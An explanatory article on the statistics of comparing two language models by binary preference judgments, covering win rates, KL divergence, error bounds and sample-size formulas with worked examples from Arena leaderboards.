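# How many binary preference judgments it takes to tell two models apart

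## The question and the quantities that answer it

A common way to compare two language models is to give both the same prompt, show their answers to a judge, who may be a person or another model, and record which answer the judge prefers. Developers use these comparisons to assess qualities that a test with an answer key does not capture, such as how useful or well written a reply is. Suppose a team collects 100 judgments, and the new model, B, wins 56 while the old model, A, wins 44. The team needs to know whether judges tend to prefer B or whether B came out ahead by chance.

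Luck could plausibly explain a 56 to 44 split. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 56 times or more in about 14% of attempts, and the count is at least that far from 50 in either direction in about 27%. A team that unknowingly compared a model with an exact copy of itself would therefore, ignoring ties, see a split at least this lopsided more than a quarter of the time. But the result isn't evidence that the models are equal either, since 56 wins is also the expected result if judges favour B 56% of the time. The practical problem is how many judgments it would take to distinguish these two explanations.

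### A judgment as a coin toss

A judgment is one recorded answer to the question "Which of these two models' responses to the prompt is better?" The best-known collection of judgments comes from the public website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe the site's procedure in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and then picks the better answer, declares a tie or votes that "both are bad". Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote the answers. A judgment is called decisive if the voter chose one of the two responses as better.

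The win rate p is the probability that a decisive (non-tied) judgment on a randomly drawn prompt favours model B. The margin, δ = p − 1/2, is the distance of the win rate from an even split. In the example, the observed win rate is 0.56 and the margin is 0.06. The true values, which the team would find with an unlimited supply of prompts and judges, are unknown.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, codes each decisive judgment as 1 if the judge prefers B and 0 if the judge prefers A. Each judgment is then equivalent to a toss of a coin that lands on B with probability 1/2 + δ. This holds even though judges have different tastes, some prompts suit B better than others, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on different days, because a single probability fully describes an outcome with only two possible values. If half of all prompts are about coding, and B wins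 70% of judgments on those and 42% on the rest, a judgment on a prompt drawn at random favours B with probability 0.56. Given only the string of results, no one could distinguish it from tosses of a coin with that bias.

Treating judgments as coin flips requires each one to be independent of the others, which in practice means a fresh prompt and a fresh judge each time. It also requires p to stay constant while the data are collected. Chen and Zheng's team studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). Voters became harder to please but did not change their minds about which model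 was better, which is some evidence that p stays constant, at least on one website over less than a year.

The win rate depends on the prompts and the judges as well as on the two models. Visitors to Arena can enter any prompt they like. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, reports conversations in more than 100 languages, with 77% of the conversations in English. A firm whose customers only want help with tax forms could compare the same two models and find a different p.

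### Hypotheses and errors

To judge whether a result was luck, statisticians test a null hypothesis against an alternative. The null hypothesis is p = 1/2, meaning no preference for either model. The alternative can be two-sided or one-sided. The two-sided alternative, p ≠ 1/2, suits someone who wants to know whether the models differ in either direction, and it is the one Lee uses. The one-sided alternative, p > 1/2, suits a team that will release B only if it is better than A, because the team will keep A whether B is equal or worse.

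A one-sided test needs fewer wins to reach significance, but the team has to choose the direction before it looks at the results. If the team first checks which model is ahead and then runs a one-sided test in that model's favour, it doubles its chance of a false positive.

The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none. Power, written 1 − β, is the probability of declaring a difference when one of a stated size exists, and β is the probability of missing it. With 100 judgments and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the team can declare a difference under a two-sided test only if one model wins at least 61. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time, and lowering the threshold to 60 would raise the false-alarm rate to 5.7%. A one-sided test of whether B is better requires at least 59 wins for B, so 56 wins are too few under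 either test.

Suppose B's true win rate is 0.56. With the bar at 61 wins, the team would detect the difference in only about 18% of such studies, so falling short of the bar is hardly any evidence against B. If B's true win rate were 0.70, the same test would detect the difference about 98% of the time. Saying that a study "has 80% power" is therefore meaningless without giving the margin.

### The evidence in one judgment

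Comparing the number of wins with a threshold evaluates the hundred judgments together. To plan a study, it helps to know how much evidence a single judgment provides.

Suppose the judgments come from either a fair coin or a biased one that lands for B with probability 0.55. A judgment for B is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one, and a judgment for A is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as likely. The ratios of independent judgments multiply, so their logarithms add, and one can keep a running score by adding 0.0953 for every win by B and subtracting 0.1054 for every win by A. The score uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat.

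For the 56–44 result, the score is 56 × 0.0953 − 44 × 0.1054, or about 0.70 nats. Since e^0.70 is about 2, the result is twice as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. Setting the bias to the value that best fits the data, p = 0.56, raises the ratio only to 2.06, which is still weak evidence.

If the true win rate is 0.55, the score rises on average by

0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 = 0.00501 nats per judgment.

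This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true distribution over another. For a true coin with probability p and a rival coin with probability q, the formula is

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure to tell statistical populations apart, which is also the problem here, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. The divergence is zero when the two coins are the same and positive otherwise, so in the long run the score moves towards the truth. It is not symmetric, but the direction hardly matters for coins this close to even. The divergence is 0.00503 when the fair coin is the truth and the 0.55 coin is the rival, and 0.00501 when they are swapped.

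Each judgment moves the score up or down by about 0.1, which is twenty times the average gain of 0.005, so it takes many judgments to detect the gain.

The gain also shrinks quickly as the models get closer. Setting q = 1/2 and p = 1/2 + δ, and writing x for 2δ, turns the formula into

KL = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

The Taylor series of the two products are

(1 + x) ln(1 + x) = x + x²/2 − x³/6 + x⁴/12 − …

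(1 − x) ln(1 − x) = −x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/12 + …

The odd powers cancel in the sum. Half of what remains is x²/2 + x⁴/12 + …, and putting 2δ back in for x gives

KL = 2δ² + (4/3)δ⁴ + …

At δ = 0.05 the first term is 0.005 and the second adds less than 0.00001. Lee proves that for win rates from 25% to 75% (|δ| ≤ 1/4), the divergence lies between 2δ² and (9/4)δ², so it exceeds the approximation 2δ² by at most an eighth.

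So halving the margin quarters the evidence in each judgment. The margin is squared because a smaller margin makes each judgment move the score by less and also reduces B's lead over A in wins.

### Margins in Elo points

Leaderboards seldom report margins. They report ratings on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players and on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. If the gap is B's rating minus A's, then

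p = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, used Elo's method from the site's launch. In December 2023 it switched to the related Bradley–Terry model and explained the change in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The Bradley–Terry model keeps the link between rating gaps and win rates but assumes each model's strength is fixed, so the order of the votes no longer matters.

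| Margin δ | Win rate p | Elo gap | KL divergence per judgment (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 0.507 | 5 | 0.00010 |
| 0.014 | 0.514 | 10 | 0.00041 |
| 0.025 | 0.525 | 17 | 0.00125 |
| 0.040 | 0.540 | 28 | 0.00324 |
| 0.050 | 0.550 | 35 | 0.00501 |
| 0.060 | 0.560 | 42 | 0.00722 |
| 0.071 | 0.571 | 50 | 0.01025 |
| 0.100 | 0.600 | 70 | 0.02014 |
| 0.140 | 0.640 | 100 | 0.03977 |
| 0.260 | 0.760 | 200 | 0.14178 |

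A judgment between models 100 points apart provides almost a hundred times as much evidence as a judgment between models 10 points apart. The rows near the top are the relevant ones for anyone choosing among the leading models. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 18 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,521 and the tenth model had 1,498. A 5-point lead means a win rate of 0.507, and even the 28 points between first and tenth place mean only 0.540, less than the 0.56 in the example. Gaps were sometimes wider in the site's early days. In 2023, LMSYS was surprised to find the March version of GPT-4 rated 49 points above the June version that replaced it, a win rate of 0.57 for the older model.

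The conversion is approximate. Arena's ratings come from a model fitted to all pairs at once, so two models' head-to-head win rate can differ from the one their ratings imply. LMSYS also counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls ratings together. In a version of Arena's leaderboard without ties, first and tenth place are 36 points apart.

### Questions that need other methods

Deciding between A and B involves one unknown, p, and avoids two problems that arise in ranking many models. The first is that each pair gets few votes. Arena's November leaderboard had 422 models, which make 88,831 possible pairs, and its 9,191,536 votes, spread evenly, would come to about 103 per pair, no better than the inconclusive hundred in the example. A leaderboard therefore has to pool information across pairs, which Chiang and colleagues do by fitting one Bradley–Terry score per model, with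 a margin of error that covers all the scores together. The second is that the ranking has to be consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must rank above C. Researchers who compared rating systems on this requirement found that Glicko, a system from e-sports, tended to give the most consistent rankings, especially when some models had far more comparisons than others (Michigan Engineering, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, 2025).

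Developers also use preference judgments as training data, to adjust a model towards the kinds of answers that people choose. The aim then is for the model to learn preferences that carry over to new prompts. In a comparison, both models stay fixed and the judgments serve only to estimate p. Enough judgments for one purpose may be far too few for the other.

A high win rate also does not establish that B is more accurate or safer than A. A judgment compares quality as the judge perceives it, and Chen and colleagues note that perceived quality depends partly on how closely the judge looks. If A states the correct dose of a medicine in one plain sentence and B gives a wrong dose in a confident, well-organised page, a judge who does not check the figure may well vote for B. Likewise, a model that declines a dangerous request can lose to one that complies. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese-language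 report on Arena's leaderboards, carries a standing caution that the rankings reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability. Collecting more votes would estimate p more precisely but would not correct either mistake. The team has to check the answers against the facts or run a separate safety test to catch such mistakes.

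## How much information a reliable decision needs

If B's true win rate is 0.55, each judgment provides about 0.005 nats of evidence on average. To work out how many judgments it needs, a team also has to know how many nats a reliable decision takes. That total depends on the error rates the team will accept and hardly at all on the margin between the models.

### Adding up the evidence

Let P₀ stand for the null hypothesis of an even split and P₁ for an alternative with some stated margin. For n independent judgments with results Y₁ to Yₙ, the running score from the previous section is the sum

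L = ln[P₁(Y₁)/P₀(Y₁)] + … + ln[P₁(Yₙ)/P₀(Yₙ)].

If the alternative is true, the mean of each term in the sum L is the KL divergence of that judgment, so the mean of L is the sum of the divergences. This sum, K, is the accumulated information, which Lee calls the KL budget.

The terms need not be equal. Lee gives each judgment its own margin, and for small margins K is then about twice the sum of their squares. A thousand judgments at a margin of 0.05 give 5.01 nats, and 250 judgments at a margin of 0.10 give 5.03, so the two studies provide about the same amount of information. Independence does matter. If a judge sees the same two answers twice and always repeats the first vote, the second vote is certain under both hypotheses once the first is known, so its term in the sum is ln 1 = 0.

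K is the mean of the score, and the actual score varies around it. At a small margin, each judgment moves the score up or down by about 2δ, so the variance per judgment is about 4δ², twice the KL divergence of 2δ². After many judgments, the score roughly follows a bell curve with variance 2K, centred on K if the alternative is true and on −K if the null is true. The two centres are therefore 2K apart, or √(2K) standard deviations.

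K is the right quantity to count because the overlap of the two curves determines how often a test goes wrong, and that overlap depends on the margin and the number of judgments only through K. In the example of 100 judgments, a true margin of 0.06 gives K = 0.72, so the centres are only 1.2 standard deviations apart and most of the two curves overlap.

### The best possible test

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, some threshold test on the score L has the smallest miss probability among all tests whose false-alarm rate is at most α (Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito, 2026, *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*). This test chooses the alternative when L exceeds the threshold and may decide at random when L equals it.

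A test has a fixed limit on its false-alarm probability. Each string of results that the test treats as evidence for B adds its probability under P₀ to the false-alarm probability and its probability under P₁ to the power. The test therefore gains the most power by including strings in order of their ratio of P₁ to P₀, highest first, until it reaches the limit.

For preference judgments the score rises with every win for B, so the best test just counts B's wins. The one-sided threshold of 59 wins in 100 judgments corresponds to a score of 1.30 nats if the alternative is a win rate of 0.55, and 1.61 nats if it is 0.60, but the number of wins is the same. A single rule is therefore best against every win rate above 1/2, and the team doesn't need to know the margin to apply it. (The random decision only matters because wins come in whole numbers. A threshold of 59 uses 4.4% of the 5% allowance,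 and a team that wanted the rest would have to declare a difference on about a quarter of the occasions when B wins exactly 58.)

A two-sided test has no such optimum, because the best rule for detecting win rates above 1/2 counts B's wins, while the best rule for detecting win rates below 1/2 counts A's. The usual compromise is to split the allowed false-alarm rate equally between the two directions.

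### A lower limit on the errors of any test

In 1978, Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber found a simple limit on how small the errors can be when the accumulated information is K. The three-step proof here follows Canonne (2022), *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*.

Take any string of results y. If the test declares a difference on y, it adds P₀(y) to the false-alarm rate, and if it doesn't, it adds P₁(y) to the miss probability. The sum of the two errors is smallest when the test always incurs the smaller of these amounts. Call this smallest sum S:

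S = Σ min(P₀(y), P₁(y)).

Next, the probabilities under both hypotheses add up to 2, so the larger amounts must add up to 2 − S. For each y the smaller amount times the larger is P₀(y)P₁(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(Σ √(P₀(y)P₁(y)))² ≤ S(2 − S) ≤ 2S.

Finally, the sum on the left is the mean of √(P₀/P₁), or e^(−L/2), when the alternative is true. Jensen's inequality makes the mean of an exponential at least the exponential of the mean, so the sum is at least e^(−K/2) and its square at least e^(−K). Putting the steps together,

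false-alarm rate + miss probability ≥ ½e^(−K).

The error rates α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 add up to 0.15, so no test can achieve them unless K is at least ln(1/0.30), or about 1.20 nats.

Several refinements raise the figure a little. Keeping S(2 − S) instead of 2S gives 1.28 nats. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) replaces the factor 1/2 with e^(−1/e), about 0.69, which gives 1.53. A more cumbersome inequality by Igor Vajda, which Canonne also reports, gives 1.59. The better-known Pinsker inequality gives 1.45, more than the plain Bretagnolle–Huber bound, but it never requires more than 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound keeps growing as the errors shrink, reaching 13.1 nats when they sum to one in a million.

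### What the usual test needs

The standard two-sided test compares B's observed share of wins with 1/2. If there is no preference, the share has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and the test declares a difference when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 1/2. For 90% power, the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond that threshold. The margin must therefore satisfy

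δ = (1.96 + 1.28)/(2√n), or n = (1.96 + 1.28)²/(4δ²).

This is Lee's formula for the number of judgments. Each judgment provides about 2δ² nats, so the information the test needs is

K = n × 2δ² = (1.96 + 1.28)²/2 ≈ 5.25 nats.

The margin cancels, so the judgments must provide 5.25 nats in total whatever the margin, though a smaller margin requires more of them. The approximation is good for the small margins typical of close comparisons. Other error rates change only the two constants in the bracket.

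| False-alarm rate | Power | Two-sided test (nats) | One-sided test (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 3.92 | 3.09 |
| 5% | 90% | 5.25 | 4.28 |
| 1% | 80% | 5.84 | 5.02 |
| 1% | 90% | 7.44 | 6.51 |

The hundred judgments in the example, at a true margin of 0.06, provide about a seventh of the 5.25 nats.

### Why the bound lies so far below the test

The usual test needs more than four times the 1.20 nats given by the Bretagnolle–Huber bound. Most of this gap arises because the bound is loose, so the gap does not mean that the test is wasteful or that a better analysis would need only a quarter of the judgments.

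One reason is that the bound has to hold for every kind of evidence, not only for preference judgments. Consider a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy people. A single result already achieves a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%, and its KL divergence is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ 2.38 nats.

So a bound that covers all evidence cannot require more than 2.38 nats at these error rates. Preference judgments are a less efficient form of evidence. Each one carries little information and often points the wrong way, so the score varies widely. With 2.38 nats from many small judgments, a one-sided test would have about 70% power. Reaching 90% takes 4.28 nats, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma rules out any better test. Testing for a difference in both directions raises the requirement to 5.25 nats.

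Two steps in the proof weaken the bound. For nearly even coins, the mean of e^(−L/2) is about e^(−K/4), but Jensen's inequality only guarantees that it is at least e^(−K/2). The Cauchy–Schwarz step then loses another factor of two in the exponent. As a result, the bound falls like e^(−K), while the smallest possible sum of errors falls roughly like e^(−K/4). With the 0.72 nats of the example, the bound only shows that the two errors add up to at least 0.24, while those of the best test add up to about 0.55.

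Newer bounds are tighter but still leave a wide range. For nearly even coins at α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the formulas of Bruno and colleagues imply that a one-sided test needs between about 2.4 and 7.8 nats, while the direct calculation gives 4.28. Lee also proves an upper bound that matches the lower one up to unspecified constants, and notes that the theory supports the 1/δ² scaling but not the exact number in the formula. General bounds are useful for proving that a study is too small to succeed under any analysis, but the direct calculation is better for planning one.

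### Which divergence applies when

Statisticians measure the difference between two hypotheses in several ways. The appropriate measure depends on what happens to the error rates as the amount of data grows.

If a team holds the false-alarm rate at 5% and collects n judgments, the miss probability can fall roughly like e^(−nD) as n grows, by the Chernoff–Stein lemma. Here D is the KL divergence of the null from the alternative, KL(P₀‖P₁). For coins, Canonne gives its exact value as ½ ln(1/(1 − 4δ²)), which is about 2δ². If the team instead fixes the miss probability, the false-alarm rate can fall roughly like e^(−nD) with D = KL(P₁‖P₀).

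K sums the divergence in that second direction. Suppose the team requires a false-alarm rate of e^(−nr) for some constant r. Both error rates can approach 0 as n grows if r is below KL(P₁‖P₀), but if r is above it, the miss probability of even the best test tends to 1. So in a large study with K nats of information, a test with a false-alarm rate far below e^(−K) will miss nearly every real difference. Bruno and colleagues derive explicit rates for both cases at finite n.

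The lemma underestimates the number of judgments an ordinary study needs, because it ignores terms that shrink slowly. Taken literally, it gives ln 10 = 2.3 nats for a miss probability of 10%, but a one-sided test at 5% needs 4.28. Even for a miss probability of one in a million, it gives 13.8 nats, when the test needs about 20.5.

Chernoff information applies when both errors shrink together. It is the largest value of −ln Σ P₀(y)^(1−λ) P₁(y)^λ over all λ between 0 and 1, where the sum runs over the outcomes of one judgment. For nearly even coins, the maximum occurs at about λ = 1/2 and is about δ²/2, a quarter of the KL divergence, which is where the e^(−K/4) above comes from. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory*, a set of online notes, proves that at every sample size the smallest sum of errors is at most e^(−C), where C is the Chernoff information in all the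 data. The best test's errors therefore sum to at most 0.15 once K reaches 7.6 nats.

Squared Hellinger distance is H² = Σ (√P₀(y) − √P₁(y))², summed over the two outcomes of a judgment. Near an even split it is about δ². (Some definitions halve the sum, which gives δ²/2.) It suits questions about finite samples because 1 − H²/2 multiplies over independent judgments, so the value for one judgment gives the value for n. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that reducing the sum of the two error probabilities to 1/10 takes on the order of 1/H² observations. Near an even split, the number is about 2.7/H².

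| Divergence | What it governs | Near an even split | At δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | One error when the other stays fixed | 2δ² | 0.00503 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | The count at finite n, up to a constant factor | δ² | 0.00251 |
| Chernoff information | Both errors when they shrink together | δ²/2 | 0.00125 |

All three are multiples of δ², so each gives a number of judgments proportional to 1/δ². The choice between them changes only the constant, sometimes by a factor of four.

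The Hellinger result also applies only when the test is reliable enough. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) defines a test's advantage as 1 minus the sum of its error probabilities, and gives a count of order ln(1/(1 − advantage))/H² when the advantage is at least 1/3. Below that, H² alone does not determine the count, but such tests are only slightly better than guessing, so a team choosing a model would not want them.

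### When one error matters more than the other

A team may care much more about false alarms than about misses, for instance if replacing a working model is expensive. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives the number of samples needed when the two error rates differ, up to a constant factor, for any two distributions that are not too far apart.

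They start from a version of the problem with prior probabilities. Let π be the prior probability of the less likely hypothesis and η the overall probability of error that the team will accept. Always guessing the more likely hypothesis gives an error of π with no data at all, so the team must want an η below π. The formula has three parts:

- If η is between π/100 and π/4, the count is of order π ln(1/π)/I, where I is the mutual information between one observation and the identity of the true hypothesis. Roughly, the numerator is the initial uncertainty and I is the amount that one observation removes.
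- If η is between π² and π/100, the count is of order ln(π/η) times the count for an easier problem. The easier problem has prior π^(1/T) and a permitted error of a quarter of that, where T is ln(π/η)/ln 8, rounded down. The idea is to run an easier test about T times and take the majority verdict.
- If η is at most π², the count is of order ln(1/η)/H², as it is for equal priors.

A problem with a false-alarm rate α and a miss probability β corresponds to prior weights of β/(α + β) on the null and α/(α + β) on the alternative, with η = αβ/(α + β). At the customary error rates of α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the smaller weight is 1/3 and η is 1/30, which is less than (1/3)², so the plain Hellinger formula applies. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% with the same miss probability, the first part of the formula would apply instead.

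In general, it matters which hypothesis is the unlikely one. Pensia and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, one that never lands heads and one that lands heads with a small probability ε. Suppose ε is 1%, one of the coins has a prior probability of 0.1%, and the team wants an overall error of 0.01%.

If the unlikely coin is the one that sometimes lands heads, the team can assume it has the other coin until a head appears. It errs only if the unlikely coin lands no heads in n tosses, so it needs (0.99)ⁿ to be at most 1/10, which takes 230 tosses. If the unlikely coin is the one that never lands heads, the team needs a run of tails long enough to overcome the strong prior in favour of the other coin, which takes 917 tosses. In general, the two counts are of order 1/ε and ln(1/π)/ε, so the ratio of the second to the first grows without limit as π shrinks.

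The asymmetry arises because a head is conclusive and a tail is weak evidence. In a close preference comparison, neither result is conclusive, and a win for either model moves the score by almost the same amount. The mutual information is then about 2δ²π(1 − π), whichever hypothesis has the prior π. At a margin of 0.05, a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10% needs about 1,900 judgments. Swapping the two error rates changes the count by less than 1%.

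A later formula makes the symmetry visible. Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, replaced the three parts with one expression whose upper and lower limits are within a factor of four of each other. Bruno and colleagues restate it for separate error rates of at most 1/32 each. For nearly even coins, it implies that K lies between half and twice

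ln(1/(2α)) + ln(1/(2β)),

and exchanging α and β leaves this unchanged. With both error rates at 1% the range is 3.9 to 15.6 nats, and the direct calculation for a one-sided test gives 10.8.

The order of the hypotheses starts to matter again when one model wins nearly every time. At a win rate of 0.9, KL(P₀‖P₁) is 0.51 nats and KL(P₁‖P₀) is 0.37. But at that rate, 15 judgments are enough to give a two-sided 5% test more than 90% power.

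## Computing a fixed number of judgments

Dividing the information a decision needs by 2δ², the information in one judgment, gives the number of judgments. A single formula does both steps. Before collecting any data, the team chooses a false-alarm rate α, a power 1 − β, a one-sided or two-sided test, and the margin δ it wants to be able to detect. For a two-sided test, the number of decisive judgments is then

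n = (z_(1−α/2) + z_(1−β))²/(4δ²).

Here z_q is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction q of the area below it, so z_0.975 is 1.960, z_0.90 is 1.282 and z_0.80 is 0.842. A one-sided test uses z_(1−α) in place of z_(1−α/2), which at α = 0.05 means 1.645 instead of 1.960. At that false-alarm rate the formula becomes

- 2.63/δ² for a two-sided test with 90% power
- 1.96/δ² for a two-sided test with 80% power
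- 2.14/δ² for a one-sided test with 90% power
- 1.55/δ² for a one-sided test with 80% power.

(The 1.96 in the second line is (1.960 + 0.842)²/4. It matches the normal quantile only by coincidence.)

The team that saw 56 wins in 100 would need 730 judgments to detect a true margin of 0.06 with 90% power in a two-sided test. The table gives counts for other margins and some Elo gaps, all at α = 0.05 and rounded up.

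| Margin to detect | Two-sided, 90% power | Two-sided, 80% power | One-sided, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 66 | 50 | 54 |
| 0.10 | 263 | 197 | 215 |
| 0.05 | 1,051 | 785 | 857 |
| 0.02 | 6,568 | 4,906 | 5,353 |
| 0.01 | 26,269 | 19,623 | 21,410 |
| 100 Elo points (0.140) | 134 | 101 | 110 |
| 50 Elo points (0.071) | 515 | 385 | 420 |
| 10 Elo points (0.014) | 12,691 | 9,480 | 10,344 |

The margin affects the number of judgments far more than the other choices do. Raising power from 80% to 90% requires about a third more judgments, and using a one-sided test reduces the number by nearly a fifth, but halving the margin quadruples it. Confirming a 5-point lead like the one Gemini 4 Carbon had over Gemini 4 Argon in November would take about 50,700 head-to-head judgments.

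Many online calculators compute how many test items it takes to tell two accuracy scores apart, instead of how many judgments a preference test needs. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives 9,806 items for accuracies of 50% and 52% from independent samples at 80% power. Detecting a win rate of 0.52 takes half as many judgments, 4,906, because a preference test compares one unknown rate with a fixed value of 1/2, while an accuracy comparison estimates two unknown rates. The right calculator setting for a preference test is therefore "one proportion" with a null value of 0.5.

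### What the formula assumes

The formula is the normal-curve calculation behind the 5.25 nats, with the error rates left as variables. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a version for benchmark scores in the same way. The 4 in the denominator comes from the variance of a single judgment, which is 1/4 when both models are equally likely to win. Miller's version instead uses the variance of the difference between two models' scores. In Miller's example, that variance is 1/9, and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power takes 969 questions. A preference test needs 2,181 judgments to detect a margin of 0.03 with the same power, because single judgments vary more.

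The derivation makes two approximations. The first is to use the same standard deviation under both hypotheses. With a true margin of δ, the standard deviation is √(1/4 − δ²)/√n, which is slightly smaller. Some software uses this exact value. In an example from Newsom's *Power Examples* (2026), a win rate of 0.53 then needs 2,178 observations instead of 2,181. Using the exact value lowers the count from 1,051 to 1,047 at a margin of 0.05, and from 66 to 62 at 0.20. The simpler version goes back at least to a 1987 paper by the statistician Gottfried Noether, which R Documentation's *Compute power of the sign test* cites for its power calculation.

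The second approximation treats the number of wins, which is always a whole number, as following a smooth bell curve. It matters more in small studies.

### The exact test

The sign test, or exact binomial test, uses the true probabilities of each number of wins. To find its power for a given n, first find the smallest number of wins k that a fair coin reaches with a probability of at most α/2. Then calculate how often a coin with the hoped-for win rate reaches k. (Strictly, one should add the chance that the worse model wins significantly, but it is negligible here.)

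For a margin of 0.20, the formula gives 66 judgments. A fair coin tossed 66 times gives 41 or more heads 3.2% of the time, above the permitted 2.5%, and 42 or more 1.8% of the time. The test therefore requires 42 wins, and its two-sided false-alarm rate is 3.6% instead of 5%. A model with a true win rate of 0.70 gets at least 42 wins 89.5% of the time, just below the 90% power assumed in the formula.

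Adding or removing a few judgments has odd effects:

| Judgments | Wins required | Actual false-alarm rate | Power at a margin of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 41 | 4.6% | 91.0% |
| 66 | 42 | 3.6% | 89.5% |
| 67 | 42 | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| 68 | 43 | 3.8% | 90.9% |
| 69 | 44 | 2.9% | 89.5% |
| 70 | 44 | 4.1% | 92.2% |

Adding a 66th judgment reduces the power because it raises the number of wins required from 41 to 42. Adding a 67th increases the power because the requirement stays at 42 and B has one more chance to win. As judgments are added, power follows a sawtooth pattern, with small drops along a rising trend.

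The documentation of SAS, a statistics package, includes an example with a larger drop. In a one-sided test of whether the share of late flights has fallen from 30% to 20%, power first passes 80% at 119 flights, falls to 76% at 122 and stays above 80% only from 130. According to the documentation, the peaks occur at the same sample sizes whatever the true proportion, because they depend only on the threshold. A team can therefore choose a favourable n without knowing the margin. For a two-sided 5% test of preferences, 67 judgments are a better choice than 66 or 69 at every margin.

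Michael Chernick and C. Y. Liu suggested choosing the smallest n beyond which the power never drops below the target again. The *power oneproportion* entry in the manual for Stata, another statistics package, recommends this cautious method. In the table that n is 70, although 65 judgments already reach 90% power. Neither package's procedure solves for the exact test's n directly, so the user has to calculate the power for a range of values and find the last dip below the target.

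The formula is usually off by a few judgments. Newsom finds that the exact two-sided test needs 90 observations to detect a margin of 0.15 with 80% power, where the formula gives 88. The version with the exact standard deviation gives a lower number, so it can be further off. For a win rate of 0.75, Krishnamoorthy and Peng report in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* that this version gives 28, while the exact calculation gives 30.

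Because wins are whole numbers, the exact test's threshold is up to one win higher than the smooth curve's, and half a win higher on average. Each extra judgment adds δ to the expected number of wins above an even split, but the threshold and the spread of results also grow, so the net gain is only about δ/2. It therefore takes about 1/δ extra judgments to make up for half a win and 2/δ to make up for a whole one. Stata's optional "continuity correction" also adds about 1/δ. At a margin of 0.20, the allowance is 5 to 10 judgments on top of 66. At 0.05 it is 20 to 40 on top of 1,051, and a team that leaves it out still has 89.9% power.

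### The smallest margin a fixed budget can detect

Often the budget comes first, because the team has money for 500 judgments or has inherited a data set of that size. The minimum detectable margin is then the formula solved for δ, or, in the words of *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), "the same power calculation in reverse":

minimum detectable margin = (z_(1−α/2) + z_(1−β))/(2√n).

For a two-sided test at α = 0.05 this is 1.62/√n with 90% power and 1.40/√n with 80%.

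| Judgments | Margin detectable with 90% power | The same in Elo points | Margin detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.162 | 117 | 0.140 |
| 500 | 0.072 | 51 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 36 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 11 | 0.014 |

A hundred judgments are enough to reliably detect only a large gap between two models. The exact test needs a slightly larger margin, about 0.166, for 90% power.

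The minimum detectable margin is larger than the smallest observed margin that is significant. With 100 judgments, 61 wins are significant, so an observed margin of 0.11 is enough. The minimum detectable margin refers to the true margin, which must be well above 0.11 for a model to win at least 61 judgments nine times out of ten.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this distinction for benchmark comparisons. It uses McNemar's test, which is a sign test on the questions that only one of two models answers correctly. The paper's formula is the one above in different units. It adds that effects below the minimum are "more often missed than found", which is a little too pessimistic, because a study detects a true margin between the significance threshold and the minimum more often than not. A true margin equal to the threshold has about a 50% chance of detection,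 and the threshold is 70% of the minimum detectable margin at 80% power (60% at 90% power).

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a small study of personalised assistants, asked people to choose between pairs of responses, one of them personalised, and counted each participant as one observation. Its power analysis called for 32 participants to detect a win rate of about 0.74 with 80% power, and the study had 34. Participants chose the personalised response 62% of the time, a margin of 0.12 over chance. With 80% power, 34 participants are enough to detect a margin of 0.24, but detecting 0.12 would take about 137. The study sensibly treats the 62% as descriptive evidence, not a definitive estimate.

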